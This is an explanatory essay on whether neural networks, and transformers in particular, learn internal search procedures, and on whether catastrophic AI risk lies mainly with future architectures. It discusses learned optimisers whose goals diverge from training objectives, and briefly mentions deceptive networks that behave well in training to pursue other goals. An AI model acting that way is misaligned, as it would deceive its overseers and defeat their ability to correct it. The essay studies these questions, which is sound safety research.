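# Internal search in neural networks, and whether catastrophic risk lies with future architectures

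## What does it mean for a neural network to search?

Search is one of the oldest techniques in artificial intelligence. A program that searches looks through possibilities, such as the moves open to a chess player or the roads out of a city, and picks one that serves a goal. For decades programmers wrote such procedures by hand. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour through training, and it is hard to tell from the outside what procedure a trained network runs. Some AI safety researchers think a network with a general ability to search would be especially dangerous, because it could find effective plans for goals its developers never intended. Some of them also think that the networks behind today's language models cannot have this ability, and that catastrophe is therefore mainly a risk from designs nobody has built yet.

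### Networks, transformers and tokens

A neural network is a mathematical function arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (its weights), adds up the products, applies a simple operation and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's activations. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

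Large networks have billions of weights, which are learned through training rather than set by hand. Training starts from random values and measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process over an enormous number of examples. This method is called gradient descent. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

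Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. An operation called attention moves information between tokens, so the activations for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for. In the standard design, each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of passes.

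One of the leading models may now be an exception. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a report that part of Astra sends activations through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited the technique. He also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

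Depth here means serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. It is much smaller than the total computation, because a network does most of its arithmetic in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds if each round adds the numbers in pairs. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) found that one forward pass needs at most 4,490 serial steps in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 in the largest.

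### What counts as search

Much of the debate starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, so good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

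Gradient descent is also an optimiser, since it searches possible weights for ones that reduce the error. The network it produces is usually more like the cap, but it could be one that itself compares plans against a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. In their hypothetical example, a program rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for red things instead.

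Ivan Vendrov used a different test in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Gradient descent and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, are clear examples. A thermostat has a target temperature but clearly doesn't search, because it never weighs one action against another.

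In the comments on Vendrov's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that listing actions and evaluating their consequences is only brute force, a wildly inefficient way to search. He defines a general-purpose search as a procedure that takes a problem or goal from a broad class, though not necessarily every possible problem, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. How it finds the plan does not matter. Wentworth cares most that the procedure is retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal and return a plan for that one.

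Wentworth's illustration is a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. It is tempting to picture search as proposing whole routes and throwing away the bad ones, but A* works on smaller problems. It builds partial routes, from Los Angeles to places such as San Francisco or Sacramento, and always extends the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the road distance covered to reach place $n$ and $h(n)$ is the straight-line distance from there to Seattle. The second term is a heuristic, a shortcut that narrows the options. It comes from an easier version of the problem in which the car can ignore the roads, and it never overstates the distance still to go.

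Sacramento is about 390 miles from Los Angeles by road and 620 miles from Seattle in a straight line, for an estimated total of 1,010. For Phoenix, the distances are 370 and 1,110, for a total of 1,480. The whole drive to Seattle is only about 1,140 miles, so A* finds the route without examining any road that leads on from Phoenix. The heuristic lets it rule out every route through Phoenix without listing them. To plan a drive to Denver instead, A* only has to measure $h$ to Denver. It can also solve part of its own problem, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento, because that is route-finding too.

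The two definitions differ most in how they classify people. Vendrov observed that a human problem solver may evaluate a few dozen possibilities directly and leave the rest to abstraction and analogy, which he would call "not very search-like". Wentworth considers the same person a prime example of general-purpose search. Vendrov also thought Wentworth's definition would wrongly include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations that computes the answer without trying any candidates. Another commenter worried that the definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This rules out most lookup tables, but "broad class" has no sharp boundary and linear equations are a fairly broad class, so Gauss-Jordan elimination may still qualify.

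The choice of definition affects what an experiment can show. If researchers look inside a network and find no set of competing candidates, that is evidence against search in Vendrov's sense but has little bearing on search in Wentworth's. To test for Wentworth's kind, researchers would change the goal and check whether the network produces plans that suit the new one. The argument about architectures mainly concerns Wentworth's kind, but it also requires the search procedure to be compact, meaning that it takes up fewer weights than the stored responses it replaces.

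### Direct and amortised optimisation

A second distinction, which comes from statistics, is about when a system does the work of finding a solution. Beren Millidge set it out for AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser works out a new solution for each problem. An amortised optimiser uses a large set of past problems and their solutions to learn a mapping from problems to solutions, then applies it to new problems. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over all the uses.

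Chess has examples of both kinds. A tree search starts from the current position, generates the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works back to the move with the best prospects. As Millidge points out, such a program needs only the rules and a lot of computation. A policy network takes in the position and returns a move, or a probability for each move, in one forward pass. It needs training on millions of games to play well.

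Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much each method contributes. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a DeepMind program in which a tree search uses a network's judgement of moves and positions. AlphaZero's policy network alone rated 1777 Elo, the usual scale of chess strength. With 400 simulations of tree search per move, AlphaZero rated 2470. Under the standard Elo formula, the stronger version would take about 98% of the points against the weaker one. Search raised Leela Chess Zero, a later program with a similar design, from 2292 to 2858. Yet Leela's policy network without search came within 180 points of AlphaZero with search, so a good enough mapping can replace much of what search contributes.

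Ruoss and colleagues took amortisation further. They used Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine, to produce 15.3 billion evaluations of moves in particular positions, which took about 8,864 days of computing time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. Without tree search, the transformer rated 2299 in the tournament, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations rated 2711. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the transformer reached 2895, which is grandmaster level, though the two rating scales are not comparable. Stockfish had done most of the searching beforehand, and training had stored much of the results in the transformer's weights. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the transformer had also learned to look ahead internally.

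Even this "searchless" player searches a little in Vendrov's sense. To choose a move, it runs the network once for each legal move, roughly 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. This search is only one move deep. According to Vendrov, AlphaZero's tree search considers tens of thousands of positions.

There are many mixtures between pure search and pure heuristics. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, offers a way to think about them. Picking one option out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits of narrowing down, which can come from heuristics, search, or both. Suppose a player has 1,024 possible plans, and a learned feel for the position cuts them to eight before the player compares any. The heuristic has supplied seven of the ten bits, and comparing the remaining plans supplies the other three. Master chess players do something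 similar when they see a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, an advantage that disappears on boards with randomly placed pieces.

Better heuristics leave fewer options to compare. Vendrov remarked that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. He also would not call a network very search-like if it only ran a few steps of gradient descent during a pass, because most of the optimization would have gone into producing the good starting point. So a plain yes or no answer to whether a network searches will often be misleading. One has to ask how much of the narrowing of options happens when the network makes a decision, and over how wide a range of goals.

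### Where the search can happen

In a language model the network is only one part of a running system, and search could sit in three different places.

Search could take place inside a single forward pass, with early layers representing possible plans and later layers comparing them. The whole search would have to fit within the serial depth of the pass. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, even very wide circuits cannot solve certain planning problems if their depth is low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this result to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one pass. The result does not rule out smaller amounts of planning.

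Search could also stretch across tokens. A model can write down a possible step, read it back, find a flaw and write down another. Developers now train models to write out long reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information in a standard transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a pass. Attention can look back at the activations for previous tokens, but it cannot carry a late layer's result to an early layer. Only a written token can do that, because it enters the first layer on the next pass. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the text at some point. For the same reason, Sheffield and colleagues count the unwritten depth of a model that reasons in ordinary text as that of a single pass, however much it writes.

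Search can also happen in a third place, the ordinary software around the model. A program can sample several continuations from the model, use the model to score them, keep the promising ones and repeat. AlphaZero's tree search also runs outside the network. DeepMind's programmers wrote it, and the network only supplies the move probabilities and position evaluations that guide the search.

The word "internal" can mislead because it is used in two senses. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "internal planning" for plans that a model develops in its own text, as opposed to external search around the model. In the debate about architectures, "internal" usually means inside one forward pass, with nothing written down. Millidge distinguishes optimisers that form within one pass from those that form across several,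 and evidence for one kind is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Three claims

The view that catastrophe is a matter for future architectures runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that current networks lack compact general-purpose search within a forward pass. This claim is about mechanism, so experiments on trained networks can provide direct evidence for or against it. It is compatible with a network that looks a few moves ahead in chess, which is a single task, and with a model that searches by writing out steps, which takes many forward passes.

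Another claim is that the kind of AI these researchers fear, one that competently pursues its own goals in situations it has never met, needs such a search procedure. This claim has little support. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent, but acknowledged in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Looking inside today's models cannot settle the question. Thane Ruthenis makes the related argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that studies of present systems and the classic arguments about risk are about different things, so the two are more compatible than they seem.

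The last claim, that catastrophic risk therefore lies mainly with later architectures, does not follow from the other two. Together they would show at most that a current network cannot become the feared kind of AI within a single pass. The stronger conclusion also requires arguing that search in written text or surrounding software does not make up for the missing internal search, and that systems without internal search cannot do comparable damage some other way. Vendrov doubted inner search but allowed that search and control (steering by feedback, as a thermostat does) could both be lethal at high enough capability. The claim about risk could also be true even if the claim about search is false. Today's networks might contain a weak general search procedure, with most of the danger still to come from designs that can run a much stronger one.

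## Why would training favour a network that searches?

Nobody writes a search procedure into a language model's weights, and training can favour any procedure that reduces the training error. People who expect trained networks to search therefore have to explain why training would produce a search procedure rather than a huge collection of specific responses. Their main explanation is that search is compact.

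### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could favour search on tasks that require very complicated behaviour, because search is a simple way to produce it. A good Go player, for example, has to respond well to an enormous number of positions. A network that searches only has to encode how to find a good response, not the responses themselves, and training tends to pick the simpler of two solutions that work equally well. It also needs less built-in knowledge about which features of a situation matter, since it can work some of that out as it runs. Search simplifies the network most when situations differ in their details but share a common structure, as Go positions do. It would not simplify a network that had to classify random noise, because noise has no structure to exploit.

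The same paper has a simple model of why variety matters. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining options. It can spend $f(x)$ of those bits on building a procedure that contributes $x$ bits of its own in every situation, and it has to spread the rest over all $N$. Each situation then gets a total of

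$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest. Say that $P$ is 10,000 and that a procedure worth 20 bits costs 2,000 to build. With ten situations, search is a bad deal: each situation gets 1,000 bits without it and 820 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 28 with it. Search starts to pay when $N$ exceeds $f(x)/x$, which is 100 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, since much of what a network learns about one situation usually helps with others, and that makes stored heuristics cheaper than the formula implies.

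The argument also requires gradient descent to favour compact solutions, and Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) offers a reason why it would. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A solution that depends on only some of the weights leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space and training is more likely to land on it. Small differences in compactness produce very large differences in volume. If every weight that matters has to fall within a particular sixteenth of its range, a solution that fixes ten fewer weights fills about a trillion times as much space. Wentworth considers this the main reason why networks with more weights than they need can generalise at all.

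### A maze in bits

A small maze shows how much memory search can save. For a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, a table that gives the best of four moves for every combination of position and goal has 9,900 entries, because each of the 100 positions has 99 possible goals. At two bits per entry, the table takes up 19,800 bits.

The alternative is to store the maze and a program that searches it. The grid has 180 borders between neighbouring squares, so recording which of them have walls takes 180 bits, one per border. A breadth-first search, which spreads out from the starting square one step at a time until it reaches the goal, takes perhaps 200 characters of code, or 1,600 bits. Together the walls and the program take 1,780 bits, about an eleventh of the size of the table.

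The saving depends on having many goals. If the goal never changes, the table shrinks to 99 entries and 198 bits, far smaller than the search program. The two methods break even at about nine goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze, provided the maze was long and complicated. In their example, the network receives the maze as input and has to return a route, so it doesn't need to store the walls. But a memorised route takes only two bits per move, so the 1,600-bit search program is shorter only for routes of more than 800 moves, which is longer than any route in a 10 by 10 grid.

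If the maze changes every time, a table covering all $2^{180}$ ways to arrange the walls would need about $3 \times 10^{58}$ bits, while the search program stays the same size.

But running the search takes more computation than using the table, which needs only a single lookup. The search may have to visit all 100 squares and check each border from both sides, which makes 360 checks. If one corridor winds through the whole grid, the route can be 99 moves long, and a search that advances one square at a time needs 99 rounds, which have to run one after another.

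### Relaxed problems and subproblems

Good heuristics reduce the computation that search needs, but if a network needed a separate set of them for every task, its search procedure would no longer be as compact as the compression argument requires. Wentworth replied that general methods can generate heuristics. His main example is problem relaxation, which means dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem and using the answer to guide work on the full one. The straight-line distance heuristic in A* comes from a relaxed problem of this kind.

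His everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper needs free time, enough gas in the car and a way to get the frozen food home before it melts. Someone with a busy week can start by considering only the calendar, which leaves only a few possible times, and then check the other constraints. Looking at the calendar first also helps with planning a workout or a vacation. The heuristic depends much more on the person's circumstances than on the goal, so one set of heuristics can serve many goals.

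Leon Lang, commenting on the post, observed that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because the planner must already understand the problem well enough to know how to simplify it. That understanding takes up weights too. Relaxing the problem can also misdirect the search. Straight-line distance, for example, leads quickly to the goal in an open grid but often points into dead ends in a winding maze.

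Wentworth's other reason is that search problems contain smaller search problems. For example, the drive to Seattle includes a drive to Sacramento. Only a procedure that accepts any goal can call itself on each part. If training favours compactness, it should favour a retargetable search over one with its goal built in.

Thane Ruthenis added that an agent in the real world often faces situations for which it cannot have memorised a response, and that if failure is fatal, only agents with general methods survive. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point. Ruthenis thought that training on examples that never repeat has a similar effect. His argument is a good reason to expect generality but a weaker reason to expect search, since heuristics can also generalise to new situations.

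### The cost of running a search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov criticises the argument for measuring simplicity by description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. This measure ignores running time, so two programs of equal length score the same even if one finishes in a millisecond and the other runs until the heat death of the universe. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it randomly until it is in order. The program is very short, but it needs an average of 1.3 trillion shuffles to sort 15 items.

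Vendrov suspects that search seems natural to people because of how they write software. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers look for short programs, and the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is often an explicit search. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagined a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. (He apparently counted a whole layer as one step, which is why 50 is so much lower than the depths that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated.) Any computation used for search in such a network is unavailable for running a better policy.

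In the 10 by 10 maze, search saves about 18,000 bits of storage, which is negligible for a network with billions of weights. But it takes up to 99 rounds of computation, nearly twice the number of serial steps in Vendrov's budget. The table is therefore the better choice for such a network.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They expected pressure for short descriptions to favour learned optimisers, and pressure for short running times to work against them, because training would then do more of the work in advance and store the results. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit for a problem could be a learned optimiser. Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that heavily penalising running time would not rule out a deceptive network, meaning one that behaves well in training only to serve some other goal.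 When a commenter raised that essay, Vendrov replied that it makes a worst-case argument, which assumes that search is the solution to some task that takes the least computation. He claims that this is not true of the tasks on which developers actually train networks.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions. In an environment with few regularities, such as a maze that changes at random every time, there are no shortcuts to learn, so search takes little more computation than the alternatives. A preference for simplicity could then lead the network to learn to search. Otherwise it would have to store something like the $3 \times 10^{58}$-bit table. His objection applied only to search, and he thought training might still produce networks that steer by feedback.

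Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution produced brains that plan despite a limited energy budget. Vendrov replies that evolution selects genomes, which are too small to list every connection in a brain, so it has to favour compact descriptions. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and has no such bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues had already drawn this contrast. Vendrov added that future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for instance if they spread the work over many machines with slow links.

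One commenter thought Vendrov put too much weight on the genome, and doubted that humans could have been so successful without search. Vendrov credited culture instead, because language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge over generations. The commenter replied that culture and search can both matter, and that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without a long process of trial and error.

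### Which disagreements are about words?

Some of the disagreement in the comments on the two essays comes from different definitions of search. One commenter was sure that AlphaZero's policy network searches, because it clearly does under a broad definition. Vendrov thought it probably doesn't, because he meant a process that weighs many candidates, and he concluded that their disagreement was "probably definitions". His objection is strongest against that kind of search, because each extra candidate takes more computation. It is weaker against Wentworth's kind, which may find a good plan after considering very few candidates.

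Vendrov did change his mind about some of the substance. He called relaxation a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks and added a note about it to his essay. He thought the argument from subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly.

He still rejected the claim about volume, which is a disagreement about training. He thought overparameterised networks generalise because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Weight decay favours solutions with a small norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, but a solution with a small norm need not have a short description. As a test, he proposed that if the volume argument were right, engineers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to a tenth or a hundredth of its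 size. In his experience, they could compress such models only to about half their size before performance fell sharply.

Lucius Bushnaq answered that half is already a lot. Tens of billions of free directions would make a solution astronomically more likely, because they increase the volume of parameter space it occupies. He also doubted that free directions always line up with individual weights, so a network might have many free directions but few weights that an engineer could remove. Both replies seem right, so the compression test is weak evidence either way.

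Vladimir Nesov defended the volume argument in a separate thread. He reasoned that gradient descent starts at a random point and simple behaviours fill more of the space, so whatever it finds will tend to be relatively simple. Vendrov's counterexample was a model consisting of a single square matrix of weights. A matrix of random numbers usually has no shorter description than the list of its entries, so simplicity gives almost no advantage there. Nesov had already conceded that the argument fails if every setting of the weights counts as a separate behaviour, since it depends on many different settings behaving in nearly the same way.

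Bushnaq suspected that a small norm and a short description might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said this was "definitely a crux for me", meaning that the answer could change his view.

### What does gradient descent tend to find?

Research from before and after this exchange leaves little doubt that neural networks favour simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that this preference exists before any training, because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions that take seven binary inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible inputs and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100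 million times and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$, within a bound of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

They then weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. When the correct function was simple, networks trained this way on 64 of the 128 inputs made many more errors on the other 64 than the original networks did. So the preference affects what networks learn.

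It is not clearly a bias towards short programs, though. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of outputs, as the software that makes zip files does. A list with few repeated patterns counts as complex under this method even if a short program produced it. A pseudorandom number generator is an extreme example. A few lines of code produce output that looks like noise, and according to the 2018 paper itself, networks should fail to predict the output of a good one. Search also uses a short program to produce complicated behaviour, so evidence that networks are biased towards patterned outputs is weak evidence that they are biased towards search.

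Parity poses the same problem for the compression argument. Computing it means determining whether an odd number of certain input bits are ones. The rule is very short, yet *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes it as a classic hard case for gradient-based learning. For a broad class of learning methods, the worst cases require exponentially many queries, although networks can learn some versions under favourable conditions. Hubinger and colleagues had warned of a related problem with search, which is that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

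The claim that training follows volume has better support than it had in 2022, but the experiments are small. Earlier studies disagreed. In one, random weights that happened to fit the training data did worse on new data than weights found by gradient descent. In another, most of the volume that fitted the data did about as well as gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first study had used at most 32 training examples and the second had used many more. They estimated the volumes for networks that had learned to classify 30, 300 or 600 small images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images grew. Their networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each of which could take only two values, and results from image classification are weak evidence about search.

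Volume in weight space does not by itself favour complicated behaviour. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) found a bias towards functions that barely change when the weights do, and in one setting the network collapsed to an output of zero. Complicated behaviour must therefore come from the need to fit the data, and the compression argument is about the most compact way to do that.

Two theoretical results bear directly on Vendrov's crux, and they point in opposite directions for different architectures. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same weights over and over, with weights limited to a fixed precision $\delta$. Write $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ for the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power $p$. Among all the networks that compute a function $f$, the smallest possible value satisfies

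$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

and the match becomes exact as the function grows more complex. The left side simply counts the non-zero weights if they all have the smallest allowed size. A function whose shortest program is about a million bits long would need roughly 50,000 of them. For these networks, then, Bushnaq was right, and pressure for a small norm is pressure for a short program, however long the program takes to run.

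For ordinary networks, the theory is closer to Vendrov's position. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) considered residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. He defined a norm that gives more weight to parameters with a larger effect on the output, and proved that minimising it comes close to finding the smallest circuit for the task, with at worst the square of the minimum number of parts. A circuit has no loops, so its size counts every operation, including repeated ones. Jacot points out that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the program's running time is much longer than its description. This is often true of search programs.

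Both theorems describe the best possible weights, and gradient descent may not find them. Musat also found that the result for norms is hard to extend to volume. When he considered ever larger looped networks with independent random weights, either almost none had a small norm or almost none produced any output.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, returned to volume with a more precise definition. He measured the description length of a network's behaviour as

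$$C = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{volume of weight settings that behave almost identically}}{\text{volume of all allowed weight settings}}\right),$$

so every halving of the volume adds one bit. He showed that an idealised learner that starts with all settings equally likely, and updates on the data by Bayes' rule, will predict almost as well as any network in the space, with a total penalty of about $C$ bits. A similar result holds for a learner that chooses among computer programs with strict limits on time and memory. That second learner combines Wentworth's view with Vendrov's, because it favours short programs but only considers those that finish within the budget. It would favour search whenever search was both compact and affordable.

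Real networks may not resemble that learner. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* includes the objection that gradient descent makes only local changes, so it is a completely different algorithm from one that weighs all settings at once. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters less when there is plenty of data. *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning works because it finds simple algorithms built from reusable parts, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs a formal theory.

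Bushnaq also doubted that every architecture favours behaviours with short, fast programs. He had expected any network that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory to favour them, including recurrent networks and transformers that write out their reasoning. But proving this for such transformers was harder than he had thought, and he left open whether the architecture needs some further property.

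## Do transformers lose the advantage of a compact search procedure?

The compression argument assumes that a network stores its search procedure once and runs it as often as a problem requires. Ordinary computer programs can do this because they can contain loops. A standard transformer cannot loop within a forward pass, so it may have to store the same procedure many times. With enough copies, the search would take up more weights than the responses it was supposed to replace.

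### The unrolled loop

In early 2025 Fiora Sunshine made this argument in an unfinished post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*. The post criticises a comparison often made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who have their own goals, and who enjoy sex but invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects training to give AI systems their own goals in much the same way. Sunshine agrees that both processes can create goals that later stop serving their original purpose, but thinks only natural selection is likely to build an internal optimiser that pursues them.

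An optimisation algorithm repeatedly proposes and evaluates candidates. A single genetic mutation can add a structure that acts repeatedly, because cells use the same gene to make the same protein many times and a neuron can fire many times over a lifetime. In the analogy, a network's weights correspond to genes and a forward pass corresponds to a lifetime, but a transformer uses each layer's weights at only one depth. To evaluate a second idea in light of the first, it needs a later layer that has also learned to evaluate ideas. Sunshine calls this an "incredibly gerrymandered setup" that gradient descent is unlikely to find.

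If that is right, Hubinger and colleagues were wrong to call search compact. A search procedure is compact in a programming language that has loops, but a network without loops has to implement every iteration separately. Sunshine exempts recurrent networks from the argument and writes in a footnote that networks with loops "scare me a bit more".

Sunshine stopped writing after finding a paper that suggested small transformers can learn to run something like gradient descent within a forward pass. The draft ends by calling its thesis falsified, and in the comments Sunshine described the idea about genes and weights as "apparently wrong". A note later added at the top reinstated the thesis, on the grounds that the finding concerned simplified one-layer transformers trained on particular problems, so looping optimisers could still be hard for gradient descent to discover in general. That reply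 is fair, but it leaves a weaker claim about how easily training finds such algorithms, and a few more examples from realistic networks would count heavily against it.

Beren Millidge had put forward a more tentative version in 2022, in a postscript to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. He noted that current networks have a forward pass of fixed length, no recurrence and no support for the branching computations that tree search requires. He thought this made *powerful* inner optimisers "quite challenging" to implement, which does not rule out weak ones. He was fairly uncertain even about that, and thought larger networks or better architectures might change it.

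### Fifteen steps in sixty layers

Suppose, for illustration, that a transformer has 60 layers with a billion weights each, and that one round of proposing and evaluating takes four layers. At most 15 rounds fit into a forward pass, and fewer in practice, since some layers have to read the input and prepare the output. If each round uses all the weights in its layers, 15 rounds take 60 billion weights. A looped network would reuse the same four layers for every round, so it would need only 4 billion weights and could run a sixteenth round without adding more.

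Let $s$ be the number of weights that one round takes, $k$ the number of rounds and $T$ the number of weights needed to store the responses instead. Search saves weights in a looped network if $s < T$, but in a transformer only if

$$k s < T.$$

If storing the responses would take 40 billion weights, the looped search needs a tenth as many. The transformer's search saves weights only if it runs for fewer than ten rounds.

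A transformer therefore needs a copy of the search procedure for every round, and it can't run more rounds than its layers allow. How much the copying matters depends heavily on the task. In the 10 by 10 maze from the previous section, the search program took 1,600 bits and might need 99 rounds. If every round needed its own copy, the copies would take 158,400 bits, eight times as much as a table of all the answers. Up to 12 copies would still be smaller than the table. But if the maze changes every time, the table becomes so large that 99 copies of a short program are tiny by comparison. So copying can cancel the space saved by search on a narrow task, but it hardly matters on very varied tasks, where Hubinger and colleagues most expected to find search.

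The limit on the number of rounds is more serious. Even so, some algorithms get more out of each round than breadth-first search does. Suppose the network keeps a list of the shortest known distance between every pair of squares. In each round, it checks whether going through some third square gives a shorter route:

$$d(i,j) \leftarrow \min_m \big[\, d(i,m) + d(m,j) \,\big].$$

If the list is correct for all routes of up to eight moves, the next round makes it correct for routes of up to 16. Seven rounds cover 128 moves, more than any route in the maze requires. The best move is then to the neighbouring square nearest the goal.

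Seven rounds would fit into the 60 layers if each still took four layers, but they would require much more arithmetic. There are 10,000 pairs of squares and 100 possible midpoints for each pair, so every round takes a million checks, while breadth-first search needed 360 in total. Transformers are good at doing more arithmetic in fewer steps, because they do huge amounts of it in parallel. Not every problem allows this trade, though, and complexity theory gives some idea of which ones don't.

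### What a fixed number of layers rules out

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They proved that a simple kind of circuit, made of threshold gates, can compute anything such a transformer can. Each gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are ones. The circuit may get wider, within limits, as the input gets longer, but its depth stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

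These transformers therefore cannot perfectly solve several well-known problems once the inputs are large enough. These problems include planning, systems of linear equations and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most of these results depend on unproved but standard conjectures, for example that some problems with fast algorithms require more than a logarithmic amount of memory.

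Satisfiability and planning are poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to transformers, because no machine is thought able to solve them quickly in their general form. Horn satisfiability is a better example from the list, because an ordinary computer solves it easily. The task is to find out whether rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true" lead to a contradiction. A program can apply the rules repeatedly, since each conclusion may trigger another. The chain of conclusions can be as long as the list of rules, and under the conjectures no constant-depth circuit can always shortcut it.

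The theorem applies only to inputs beyond some unspecified size, so a real transformer may solve all the instances anyone gives it. It also concerns only perfect solutions. A planner that usually finds a decent plan could still be useful or dangerous, although Merrill and Sabharwal note that for some problems even an approximate answer is provably hard. Constant depth is less restrictive than it sounds, since threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply and divide long numbers. The proof also does not cover a model that reads back its own output, so written reasoning can lift the limit.

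The theorem's limit comes from constant depth, so it also applies to a looped network that always runs 15 rounds. A looped network escapes the limit only if the number of rounds can grow with the problem. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a forward pass can hold only a limited amount of step-by-step work, but not the idea that copying makes search too resource-intensive.

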